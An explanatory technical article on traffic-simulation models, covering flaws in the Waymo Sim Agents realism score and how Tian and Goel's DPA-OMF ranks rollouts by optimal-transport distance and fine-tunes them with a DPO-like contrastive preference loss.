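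Pooling the time steps discards the order of events. Montali and colleagues did this so that a model wouldn't have to brake at exactly the same moment as the recorded driver. But a car that brakes gently after a crossing can get the same values for speed and acceleration as one that brakes before it. Each feature also has its own histogram, so the score doesn't reflect whether a car was going fast while it was close to someone. A driver who slows down beside pedestrians and speeds up on the open road could have the same speeds and distances overall as one who does the opposite.

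The realism score doesn't account for the severity of a collision, so a brief scrape can count the same as a car driving through a row of parked vehicles. Cornelisse added artificial collisions to 32 copies of collision-free logs. One collision in every rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, whereas a collision at every time step of a single rollout barely changed it.

Errors in the logs cause further problems. In 5,000 training scenes, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded paths and a road departure in 16.3%. She attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors, but some of the road departures may be real, such as cars turning into driveways. She then scored a perfect copy of the logs after setting every collision and road departure to "no". This edited copy scored only 0.72 and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

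Cornelisse's test shows that a model can lose points for avoiding collisions that never really happened, but the test probably overstates the effect on trained models. SMART-R1 scores 0.955 for road departures, so its simulations usually match the log on which agents are off the road. Many of these agents may already be outside the mapped road when the simulation begins, in which case a model can match the log just by leaving them there.

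A model can score higher on realism and still have a worse collision rate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a SMART model trained on 52 days of human driving with agents that learned mostly by practising alongside copies of themselves. SMART scored higher on realism, 0.755 against 0.725, but had the worse collision rate. This is consistent with the competition's aim of matching human behaviour, but a developer who wants traffic without needless crashes has to check the collision rate separately.

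The score measures how closely the rollouts agree with recordings. No person watches the rollouts during scoring, and whether the score matches what people would judge realistic has not been tested.

### Comparing scores from different years

Waymo has changed the scoring rules several times, so the same model can have very different scores in different papers. The method that won in 2023 scored 0.5168 in its original report, *Multiverse Transformer* (2023). Montali and colleagues list its strongest version at 0.645, and Ahmadi and colleagues list the same version at 0.7469. Most of this rise comes from changes in how the score is calculated.

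On 5 December 2023, Waymo replaced its checks for collisions and road departures with more accurate ones. Its *Sim Agents (v0)* keeps the results from before that date. For the 2024 edition, Waymo smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration, adjusted the bins, corrected errors around overpasses, and began treating road users as rounded capsules instead of boxes when checking for collisions. The 2025 edition added red-light violations and the vehicle filter for time to collision. In the rules that Montali and colleagues describe, collisions and road departures had twice the weight of any other feature, but by 2025 they had five times the weight of speed.

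The ceiling of 0.722 therefore doesn't apply to models scored under later rules, and SMART-R1's score of 0.7858 doesn't mean that it drives more realistically than the people in the recordings.

Ahmadi and colleagues try to make older results comparable by applying the 2025 weights to them. Since the older editions had no check for red-light violations, the researchers assume a perfect 1 on that feature for every model, including new ones. This adds about 0.001 to the scores of recent models, which is enough to affect the ranking. Their own model, RLFTSim, gets 0.7867 this way. SMART-R1 isn't in their table, but the same assumption would also give it 0.7867.

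Differences between the leading models are small even under the same rules. Pei and colleagues list eight results for 2025, ranging from 0.7814 to 0.7858, with SMART-R1 leading the second-placed model by 0.0006. Ahmadi and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.0003 for a single model on the full validation set, so chance differences between scenes could account for much of a gap that small. However, testing both models on the same scenes makes the comparison more precise than one would infer from the standard errors alone.

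The most recent competition ran from 31 March to 22 May 2025, according to Waymo (2025). Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but on its *Challenges* page it invites researchers to keep submitting to the leaderboards. The simulation leaderboard still uses the 2025 rules. SMART-R1 ranked first when Pei and colleagues submitted it, but later entries may have overtaken it.

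## Ranking a model's rollouts by their distance from the log

The first half of DPA-OMF produces preference pairs, each with a better and a worse rollout of the same scene. Tian and Goel sample 64 rollouts per training scene from the reference model and sort them by preference distance, which measures how much a rollout differs from the log. They treat the 16 nearest rollouts as preferred and the 16 farthest as unpreferred, form 16 pairs from them, and leave the other 32 unused. The training scenes in the Waymo dataset yield about 7.8 million pairs in total, which are then used to make preferred rollouts more probable and unpreferred ones less probable.

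A rollout's label depends on how it ranks against the other 63. If the model drives into the same parked car in every rollout, the 16 closest to the log still count as preferred. In an easy scene, all 64 may look fine, but the 16 farthest from the log still count as unpreferred. Leaving out the middle half makes the two rollouts in a pair more likely to differ by a clear margin.

### Five features per agent

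The program describes each agent at each time step by five numbers, which Tian and Goel chose to capture safety, comfort and progress.

| Feature | What it describes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision status | Whether the agent is in a collision | 10 |
| Distance to road boundary | How far the agent is from the edge of the road | 5 |
| Clearance | Gap to the nearest other road user | 2 |
| Control effort | How hard the agent accelerates, brakes or steers | 1 |
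| Speed | How fast the agent is moving | 1 |

To compare a moment in the rollout with a moment in the log, the program computes a weighted Euclidean distance between the two lists of features. If $x$ and $y$ are the lists and $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$, this cost is

$$
\bar{c}(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(w_k\,(x_k-y_k)\big)^2}
$$

Tian and Goel specify the weights and the type of distance but don't write out the formula, so placing the weights inside the square is an assumption.

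The features don't include an agent's position or heading, so a car that turns left where the recorded driver turned right can still be close to the log if its speeds, gaps and other features are similar. Its displacement error, however, would be large.

### Occupancy measures

An occupancy measure describes how often a policy brings an agent into each situation and what the agent does there. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call it the policy's statistical "footprint". The usual definition, for a situation $s$ and an action $a$, is

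$$
\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\Big(P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \dots\Big)
$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following the policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and $(1-\gamma)$ makes the values add up to 1. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, if a car following the policy spends a quarter of its time waiting at junctions, that waiting makes up about a quarter of the total.

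Occupancy measures are important in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what people value from how they behave. Suppose that people drive according to some unknown reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each situation. As Zhu and colleagues show, the total reward that a policy can expect is

$$
J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}\left[R(s,a)\right]
$$

The policy enters the right-hand side only through its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same total reward, whatever $R$ is. A developer who matches the human occupancy measure exactly would satisfy the drivers' preferences without knowing them. Building on this idea, Tian and Goel regard a policy as better aligned with human preferences the more closely its occupancy measure matches that of people.

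The argument assumes that the total reward is a sum of rewards for each moment. It doesn't cover preferences about the order of events, such as stopping before a crossing instead of after it, unless the description of each moment includes enough of the past. It also applies only to exact matches. A policy whose occupancy measure is nearly right can still do badly if the remaining difference consists of collisions, so the choice of distance matters.

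DPA-OMF uses a simpler version of the occupancy measure, which it computes from a single rollout. Every time step has equal weight, and the five features take the place of the full situation and action. For agent $i$ over $T$ steps, this gives

$$
\rho^{i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_{\phi(o_t^{i})}
$$

Here $\phi(o_t^i)$ is the agent's list of features at step $t$, and $\delta$ is a unit of probability placed on that list. If a car's clearance is 3, 2 and 3 metres over three steps, its occupancy measure for clearance has two thirds of the probability at 3 metres and one third at 2 metres. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of description a "bag of states" because it records which states occurred but not when.

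The argument about rewards concerns the average of everything people would do in a situation, but the ranking compares each rollout with a single recording. As with the realism score, this can penalize a rollout just for showing a reasonable choice that the recorded driver didn't make.

### Optimal transport

KL divergence is a poor way to compare two occupancy measures of this kind, because they may have no values in common. Suppose a car keeps a clearance of 3 metres throughout the log, 2.9 metres throughout one rollout and 0.5 metres throughout another. The KL divergence between the log and either rollout is infinite, so it can't distinguish the trivial difference of 0.1 metres from the dangerous difference of 2.5 metres.

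Optimal transport measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Zhu and colleagues compare it to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Moving all the probability from 2.9 to 3 metres takes 0.1 units of work, while moving it from 0.5 to 3 metres takes 2.5.

A plan for moving the probability is called a coupling. It is a table with one row for each step of the rollout and one column for each step of the log. The entry $\mu_{t,t'}$ gives the amount of probability that moves from step $t$ of the rollout to step $t'$ of the log. No entry can be negative. Each row must add up to $1/T$, because every rollout step starts with that much probability, and each column must add up to $1/T$, because every log step has to receive that much. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains all tables that meet these conditions. For each agent $i$, the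 program finds the cheapest one:

$$
\mu^{i,*} = \underset{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T}\bar{c}\big(\phi(o_{t,s}^{i}),\,\phi(o_{t',e}^{i})\big)\,\mu_{t,t'}
$$

The letter $s$ marks the simulated rollout and $e$ the log, or expert demonstration. The preference distance between a rollout $\xi_s$ and the log $\xi_e$ of the same scene is the cost of the cheapest coupling, summed over all $N$ agents:

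$$
d(\xi_s,\xi_e) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T}\bar{c}\big(\phi(o_{t,s}^{i}),\,\phi(o_{t',e}^{i})\big)\,\mu^{i,*}_{t,t'}
$$

Tian and Goel print the log's features in both places in the last formula, which must be a misprint because their coupling formula compares the rollout's features with the log's.

The model never adds or removes road users, so each agent in the rollout corresponds to a known agent in the log. This lets Tian and Goel solve a separate problem for each agent instead of one for the whole scene. But separate couplings can match agents at the same moment in the rollout to different times in the log. Two seconds into the rollout, the program might compare a car with its logged behaviour at six seconds and the pedestrian in front of it with the log at three. Poor coordination between the car and the pedestrian then affects the distance only if it changes one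 of their features, for example by reducing the clearance.

A scene with 128 agents and 64 rollouts requires 8,192 couplings. Zhu and colleagues say the computation for an exact solution grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of steps, though faster approximations exist. Tian and Goel compute the couplings only once, when they build the pairs. They considered training directly on the preference distance or turning it into a reward for reinforcement learning, but either would require solving transport problems at every training step.

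### A close pass and a change of order

An example with only one feature, clearance, shows how the ranking works. In the log, a car passes a pedestrian, and its clearance over three steps is 3, 2 and 3 metres. In rollout A, the car is closest at the first step instead of the second. In rollout B, it passes at half a metre. Each step has a third of the probability, and clearance has a weight of 2. The last column shows the result of comparing each step with the same step of the log.

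| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Preference distance | Same-step difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 3 m | 2 m | 3 m | | |
| Rollout A | 2 m | 3 m | 3 m | 0 | 1.33 |
| Rollout B | 3 m | 0.5 m | 3 m | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For rollout A, the cheapest coupling matches the 2-metre step with the log's 2-metre step and the two 3-metre steps with the log's 3-metre steps. Nothing has to move, so the distance is 0. For rollout B, the two 3-metre steps again match exactly, but the 0.5-metre step has to move 1.5 metres to match the log's 2-metre step. The distance is

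$$
\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2\times|0.5-2| = 1.0
$$

The program ranks rollout B below rollout A, as most people probably would, because B contains a close pass that the log doesn't. The same-step comparison would rank A below B, since it penalises A twice for being early. Disregarding the order of events is useful here because a simulated car doesn't have to reach the pedestrian at exactly the same moment as the recorded one.

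In other cases the order matters. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar three-step example, where a robot that should stay in one place and then move to another gets the same score if it moves there and comes back. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where an agent that visits all its goals in reverse scores as well as one that visits them in the right order. On the road, a car that rolls through an empty crossing and then stops could score about the same as one that stops first, if its gaps to other road users and the road edge are similar at both places.

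The five features reduce this problem because each step's features are matched together. Suppose that in the log a car passes a pedestrian at 5 metres per second with 1 metre of clearance, then drives at 10 metres per second with 10 metres of clearance. In a rollout, it passes the pedestrian at 10 metres per second and slows to 5 afterwards. The realism score counts speeds and gaps separately, so these two features would have the same values in both drives. Matching the steps by clearance leaves a speed difference of 5 metres per second, which gives a distance of 5. Matching them by speed leaves a clearance difference of 9 metres, which gives 18. The preference distance is the smaller of the two, 5. It can therefore detect that a car goes too fast near people, even though it doesn't record when the car did so.

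Fu and colleagues restore some of the order by letting each step match only demonstration steps within a few positions of it, and by comparing short sequences instead of single steps. On nine simulated robot-arm tasks, their method averaged a 61.1% success rate, compared with 27.8% and 35.5% for two versions of ordinary optimal transport. Huey and colleagues object that this restriction assumes the robot moves at the same speed as the demonstrator. If their speeds differ, a slow robot that never finishes the task can score higher than one that does.

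Traffic rollouts meet this assumption better than many robot tasks, because a rollout and its log start at the same moment and both last eight seconds. However, a narrow window would penalise a simulated driver who waits two seconds longer for a pedestrian. Tian and Goel don't restrict the matching to such a window, so its effect on simulated traffic remains unknown.

### Why the heat maps show a diagonal

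Tian and Goel illustrate the preference distance with heat maps of the coupling. Each cell on the diagonal pairs a rollout step with the log step at the same time, and according to the caption, more peaks along the diagonal indicate better alignment. Tian and Goel show three rollouts of one scene, labeled aligned (distance 0.38), partially aligned (1.82) and misaligned (4.69). In the misaligned rollout, a pedestrian collides with an oncoming vehicle.

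If a rollout follows the log closely from moment to moment, matching each step with the same step of the log gives a total distance of almost zero. The coupling with the smallest total will therefore usually lie near the diagonal, even though the distance doesn't depend on order. Zhu and colleagues make the same observation about couplings between trajectories that are aligned in time.

The reverse doesn't follow, as the clearance example shows. The coupling for rollout B can lie entirely on the diagonal even though B has the close pass, while rollout A has a distance of zero but at most a third of its probability can be on the diagonal. A diagonal pattern means that the events happened in a similar order, whereas the preference distance measures how much the features differ.

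The two probably go together more often in real scenes than in this example. Every rollout starts from the same state as the log, and features such as speed change gradually, so the most similar moment is often close in time. With five features, moments far apart in time are also less likely to match by accident. Comparing a coupling with the diagonal is therefore reasonable, but the program ranks rollouts by distance alone and would put A first.

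### When units and numbers of agents affect the ranking

How much each feature counts depends on its units as well as its weight. Zhu and colleagues advise rescaling features with different units so that none dominates, but Tian and Goel don't report whether they did so. Suppose they used metres and metres per second, with 1 for a collision and 0 for none. If a car overlaps with a pedestrian for half a second out of eight, the collision feature adds 10/16, or about 0.63, to the distance for both the car and the pedestrian, or 1.25 in total. A car that drives two metres per second slower than in the log for the whole eight seconds adds 2.0. The rollout with the collision would then be closer to the log than the one with the slower car, despite the high weight on collisions.

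The sum over agents can also hide a serious fault in a busy scene. If 50 other cars each differ from their logged speeds by an extra 0.05 metres per second, they add 2.5 to the distance, twice as much as the collision. A rollout in which someone gets hit could be among the preferred ones because the rest of the traffic followed the log a little better. With 64 rollouts per scene and several million pairs, such labelling errors may largely average out, but they make any single label less reliable.

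### Testing the distance against the realism score

Before training on the pairs, Tian and Goel checked whether rollouts closer to the log are also more realistic. They sampled 128 rollouts from the reference model and ranked them by preference distance. They then computed the realism score of the rollouts ranked 1 to 32, treating them as the model's entire output. They did the same for ranks 2 to 33, 3 to 34 and so on, for a total of 97 overlapping groups. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the rollouts ranked by average displacement error (ADE), which minADE measures only for the closest rollout.

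Realism improved as ADE fell, but once the rollouts were reasonably realistic, getting closer to the recorded positions made no significant difference. The preference distance correlated more strongly with realism and remained informative over a wider range. A likely reason is that ADE weights every metre of error equally. Moving a car 30 centimetres sideways into a pedestrian adds less to ADE than moving it one metre along an empty road, whereas the preference distance has a separate term for the collision.

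Tian and Goel show this result as a plot and don't give a correlation coefficient. Neighbouring groups share 31 of their 32 rollouts, so the 97 points provide much less evidence than 97 independent groups would. The test also averages over groups of 32, while each preference pair compares two individual rollouts. A distance that ranks groups well can still get many individual comparisons wrong, especially between rollouts that are about equally far from the log. DPA-OMF avoids most of these close comparisons by using only rollouts from the two ends of the ranking.

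The comparison with ADE is also somewhat uneven. The preference distance uses features that the realism score also measures, including collisions, and both depend on the same log, so some agreement between them is built in. Tian and Goel stress that the two still differ, because the preference distance compares one rollout with the log, while the realism score estimates how probable the log is given all the rollouts together. The test supports using the distance as a quick way to find rollouts that will score well on realism. It doesn't show that people would rank the rollouts the same way, since no person judged them.

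### Which features improve the model

Tian and Goel also repeated the whole procedure, including the further training, without some of the features. "Progress" refers to speed and "comfort" to control effort. The last three columns give the parts of the realism score that measure how agents move, how they interact with each other, and how well they keep to the road.

| Features used for ranking | Realism score | minADE | Movement | Interaction | Road |
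|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.721 | 1.398 | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| Collision only | 0.724 | 1.527 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.833 |
| Progress only | 0.710 | 1.483 | 0.421 | 0.760 | 0.812 |
| Comfort only | 0.705 | 1.581 | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.820 |
| All five | 0.739 | 1.413 | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.867 |

Ranking by speed or control effort alone made the model less realistic than it was before the extra training. Tian and Goel attribute the drop to more frequent collisions. This is plausible, because a rollout can have exactly the right speeds and still contain a crash, and the program would then mark it as preferred. Ranking by speed alone raised the movement score slightly, from 0.417 to 0.421, but lowered the interaction score from 0.778 to 0.760.

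Collision status was the only feature that raised the realism score when used alone, but the gain of 0.003 is small, and Tian and Goel don't report how much the result varies between training runs. The movement score fell to 0.389, the lowest in the table. A feature with only two values also leaves many rollouts tied. If 50 of the 64 rollouts have no collisions, like the log, all 50 have a distance of zero, and the choice of which 16 count as preferred is arbitrary.

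The five features together raised the realism score by 0.018. Nearly all of this came from the road score, which rose from 0.815 to 0.867, while the interaction score was no better than with collision status alone. The distance to the road boundary is the obvious explanation, but Tian and Goel didn't test it by itself, remove features one at a time from the full set, or report results with other weights. The experiment shows that a narrow choice of features can do harm and that these five work better together than three of them do separately, but not that clearance, the feature that would register a close pass, contributed anything.

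### Chosen features or learned ones

Tian and Goel acknowledge that people don't always prefer a rollout with a smaller preference distance, and that whether they do depends heavily on the features. They chose the features by hand partly because the driving industry already uses them widely and has tested them well, which makes experiments easier to control. They add that companies often need to correct a model in one respect, such as how much progress its cars make, and can do so directly when each feature has a clear meaning. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend measures based on physics or on the task, such as safety margins, where available.

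A neural network could learn more informative features, but Tian and Goel see a risk of spurious correlations like those a model can learn from imitation. The network would also need an additional training task to make its features useful.

The main argument for learned features is that the five chosen ones leave out much of what people notice. They don't describe who has the right of way, whether the light is red, or whether the nearest road user is a pedestrian or a lorry. If a cyclist who should yield to a car crosses three metres in front of it instead of three metres behind, all five features could stay almost the same, though the driver would probably object.

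*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on robots, uses people's preferences to determine the features. A person ranks three videos, and a network learns features for which optimal transport gives small distances between videos that the person considers similar. In one task, a robot had to push objects to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. With 150 rankings, the learned distance trained a robot that did as well as one trained on the true reward. A network that used the same rankings to predict a reward directly gave high values to some of the disliked behaviour. The rankings came from a simulated person who followed a known formula, so these results don't show how well the method handles the inconsistent rankings of real people. Tian and Goel themselves point out that it has only been validated in simple simulations. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal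 Feedback* (2024) applies the same approach to robots that act on camera images.

Learning the features this way requires human rankings, which DPA-OMF is meant to avoid, though perhaps not many. The robot task used 150 rankings, compared with millions of pairs in DPA-OMF, and once the features are learned, a program can rank new rollouts without more human input. Traffic scenes with dozens of agents would probably need far more rankings than a toy task with one robot. A network can also learn a score from automatic labels, as Wang and colleagues do for their traffic simulator, but those labels come from hand-written rules, so someone still has to decide what counts as bad driving.

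A less labor-intensive compromise would be to keep the five features and use a small set of human rankings only to adjust their weights. The rankings could show whether a collision should count for more than ten times as much as a difference in speed, but no choice of weights would account for right of way, which the features don't measure.

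## Training on the ranked pairs

The second half of DPA-OMF uses the ranked pairs to change the model's probabilities. Tian and Goel do this with contrastive preference learning, a method first tested on simulated robots. It is closely related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a better-known method for language models.

### From rankings to probabilities

A ranking records which of two rollouts is better, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, assumes that each option has a hidden score, and that the further one option is ahead, the more often people choose it. If the two rollouts have scores $r^+$ and $r^-$, the probability that someone prefers the first is

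$$
P(\xi^+\succ\xi^-) = \frac{e^{r^+}}{e^{r^+}+e^{r^-}} = \sigma(r^+-r^-), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

Two rollouts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance of winning is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, its chance is 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

Chatbot developers have often used this model in two stages. They train a separate network to predict the scores from people's rankings, and then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combined the two stages into one. They began with the usual goal of the second stage, which for traffic rollouts would be

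$$
\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\left[r(\xi)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})
$$

The first term favours rollouts with high scores. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards outputs whose predicted scores are inaccurate, or produce the same few high-scoring outputs every time. In a traffic simulator, such repetition would make the 32 generated futures nearly identical.

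The policy that best meets this goal in a scene $c$ is

$$
\pi^*(\xi\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\xi\mid c)\,e^{r(\xi)/\beta}
$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each rollout by a factor that grows with the rollout's score. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a rollout in which a car waits for a pedestrian scores 0.2 higher than one in which the car squeezes past. If the reference model assigns the two equal probability, the best policy makes the first about 7.4 times as likely as the second, because $e^{0.2/0.1}\approx 7.4$.

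$Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible rollout, and with 169 tokens and 16 steps a single agent already has about $4\times10^{35}$ of them. DPO avoids this sum. Solving the equation for the score gives

$$
r(\xi) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\xi\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\xi\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)
$$

Both rollouts in a pair come from the same scene, so $Z(c)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry probability then depends only on how much more or less likely each rollout is under the policy than under the reference model. A developer can train the policy directly to predict the rankings, without a scoring network or reinforcement learning.

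### Contrastive preference learning

DPO treats a whole answer as a single choice, whereas driving consists of many choices in a row. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived a similar loss for sequences of actions. They also question the assumption that people prefer the sequence with the higher total reward. Suppose a driver cares only about crossing a junction, which takes more than eight seconds. In an eight-second sequence, a car that edges forward and a car that reverses both earn no reward, but people would prefer the first.

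Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that people judge regret, meaning how much worse each action was than what the best policy would have done. The negative of the regret at one step is the advantage, $A^*(s,a)$, of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Learning advantages directly is difficult. However, in a type of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, the advantage has a simple relationship to the best policy:

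$$
A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)
$$

Actions that the best policy is more likely to choose have less regret. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight variety gets. With this equation, the policy's own probabilities can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

Tian and Goel apply the method to many agents at once and, as in DPO, compare each probability with the reference model's. The loss to minimise is

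$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_t^+\mid\mathbf{a}_{<t}^+,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathbf{a}_t^+\mid\mathbf{a}_{<t}^+,c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_t^-\mid\mathbf{a}_{<t}^-,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathbf{a}_t^-\mid\mathbf{a}_{<t}^-,c)}\right]\right)\right]
$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t^+$ stands for the tokens of all agents at step $t$ of the preferred rollout, $\mathbf{a}_t^-$ stands for those in the unpreferred one, and $\gamma$ can give later steps less weight. Tian and Goel print this expression with its minus sign but say to maximise it, which would make the unpreferred rollouts more likely. This must be a misprint, since the original method minimises the loss and the preferred rollouts become more likely in their results.

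Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method, in which each sequence consists of one action and both start from the same situation. Here, a rollout's probability is the product of its step probabilities, so if $\gamma$ is 1, the sum over steps equals the log-ratio for the whole rollout. The loss is then exactly DPO's applied to whole rollouts, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the last of the 16 steps would have less than half the weight of the first. Tian and Goel don't give the value of $\alpha$ or $\gamma$, so a reader can't tell how far their loss departs from DPO.

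Hejna and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons from someone who ranks by regret with some random error, the contrastive preference learning loss leads to the policy that is best by that person's standards. This guarantee doesn't apply to DPA-OMF, which ranks rollouts by a fixed formula instead. A test with simulated walking robots suggests that the way pairs are ranked could matter. On one dataset of human rankings, contrastive preference learning scored 48.3, while two methods that learn a reward first scored 71.6 and 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that it did badly because a single person had ranked the pairs by rules planned in advance. On another dataset, it scored 109.1, against 88.6 for the next best method.

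### One pair, step by step

Suppose a car waits for a pedestrian in the preferred rollout and passes very close to them in the unpreferred one. When the extra training begins, the model is identical to the reference model, so all the log-ratios are zero. The model therefore gives the correct ranking a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.693.

Some updates later, the log-ratios might add up to +2 for the preferred rollout and −1 for the unpreferred one. The model now makes the first about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model did, and the second about 0.37 times as likely. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1, the probability of the correct ranking and the loss are

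$$
P=\sigma\big(0.1\times(2-(-1))\big)=\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.574, \qquad -\log P\approx 0.554
$$

The next update follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters alters the loss fastest. Rafailov and colleagues derive it for DPO, and in the notation used here it is

$$
\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,(1-P)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\xi^+\mid c)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\xi^-\mid c)\Big]
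$$

Moving against this gradient raises the preferred rollout's probability and lowers the unpreferred one's. The factor $1-P$ scales the update. It is 0.426 in this example, but it would be 0.574 if the two log-ratios were swapped, so that the model ranked the pair wrongly, and 0.047 if the preferred rollout's log-ratio were 30 above the other's. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, their language models could degenerate.

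The loss depends only on the difference between the two sums. Sums of −5 and −8 give the same loss as +2 and −1, but a sum of −5 means the preferred rollout has become about 150 times less likely than before. The lost probability must go to rollouts outside the pair, which could be better or worse than either.

Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with three actions, only two of which appear in comparisons. For driving, suppose that holding speed and braking each win half of their comparisons, and that no pair includes swerving. A policy that holds speed half the time and brakes half the time has a loss of 0.693 per comparison, and so does a policy that does each 10% of the time and swerves the other 80%. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities doesn't help, because each policy gives the two compared actions equal probability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes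 DPO's use of the reference model as an implicit limit on drift, but this limit is weak where the pairs don't cover the alternative actions.

To fix this, they multiply the unpreferred sequence's sum of log-probabilities by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1, the loss rises to 0.88 for the first policy and to 1.43 for the one that swerves, so training favours actions that appear in the data. Tian and Goel's loss has no such factor, but the problem affects their method less than the three-action example suggests. Their rollouts come from the reference model itself, so a swerve that the model often makes will probably appear in some pairs.

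### What the extra training changed

Tian and Goel compared DPA-OMF with three alternatives that start from the same reference model and train it for the same 200,000 extra steps. One uses the same loss but ranks the rollouts by ADE instead of the preference distance. The other two use no pairs and train the model to copy its own best rollouts, chosen by ADE in one case and by the preference distance in the other.

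| Extra training | Realism score | minADE | Movement | Interaction | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.721 | 1.398 | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| DPA-OMF | 0.739 | 1.413 | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.867 |
| Pairs ranked by ADE | 0.714 | 1.379 | 0.393 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Copying the best by preference distance | 0.723 | 1.428 | 0.410 | 0.781 | 0.826 |
| Copying the best by ADE | 0.715 | 1.392 | 0.406 | 0.773 | 0.816 |

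Weights of 0.20 for movement, 0.45 for interaction and 0.35 for the road reproduce most of the realism scores that Tian and Goel report. With these weights, DPA-OMF gains 0.018 from the road score and 0.004 from interaction, and loses less than 0.001 from movement. These changes add up to slightly more than the reported gain of 0.018, so the breakdown is approximate.

Training on the ranked pairs mainly improved how well the agents keep to the road, although collisions with pedestrians and parked cars were among the main reasons for correcting the model. The interaction score, which includes collisions and the distance to other road users, rose by only 0.008. Tian and Goel don't report collision rates, so the number of crashes the training prevented is unknown. The minADE rose slightly, by 1.5 centimetres, but this is less of a concern because the preference distance doesn't use positions.

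Tian and Goel also compare the models on two example scenes, showing the most probable of 64 rollouts sampled from each model. In the rollouts from the reference model and the three alternatives, they mark faults such as a collision, a failure to yield and too small a sideways gap. They describe DPA-OMF's rollouts as closer to the log. These pictures reveal little about rare faults, because a model that hits a pedestrian in three of its 64 rollouts will usually look fine in its most probable one.

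Tian and Goel describe the corrected model, which has one million parameters, as comparable to much larger ones, but it closed a little under half of the gap to SMART, which has 102 million. Their comparison with the 35-million-parameter Trajeglish isn't usable, because both the preprint and the conference version give Trajeglish exactly the same three component scores as DPA-OMF but a realism score of only 0.721. The weights above would give about 0.740 for those components, so the error is probably in the Trajeglish row.

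### Why copying the best rollouts gained little

The simpler way to use a ranking is to train the model to copy the top-ranked rollouts. For each scene, the program keeps the 32 sampled rollouts nearest to the log, and the model trains on them as if they were recordings. This raised the realism score by only 0.002, a ninth of DPA-OMF's gain.

Tian and Goel tracked the likelihood each model assigned to the preferred and unpreferred rollouts during training. DPA-OMF made the preferred rollouts more likely and the unpreferred ones less likely. Copying made both more likely, and Tian and Goel suggest this is because both kinds come from the same model and so resemble each other.

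Training a model to copy the good rollout could also make the bad one more likely, because the two are so similar. In an invented example, two rollouts of a car are identical for 12 steps, but at step 13 the car brakes for a pedestrian in one and keeps going in the other. Copying the first rollout might raise the log-probability of each of the 12 shared tokens by 0.02, which adds 0.24 to both rollouts. If it also lowers the log-probability of keeping going by 0.10, the bad rollout's log-probability through step 13 still rises by 0.14. In DPA-OMF's loss, the shared tokens appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and training can act only on the steps where the two rollouts differ.

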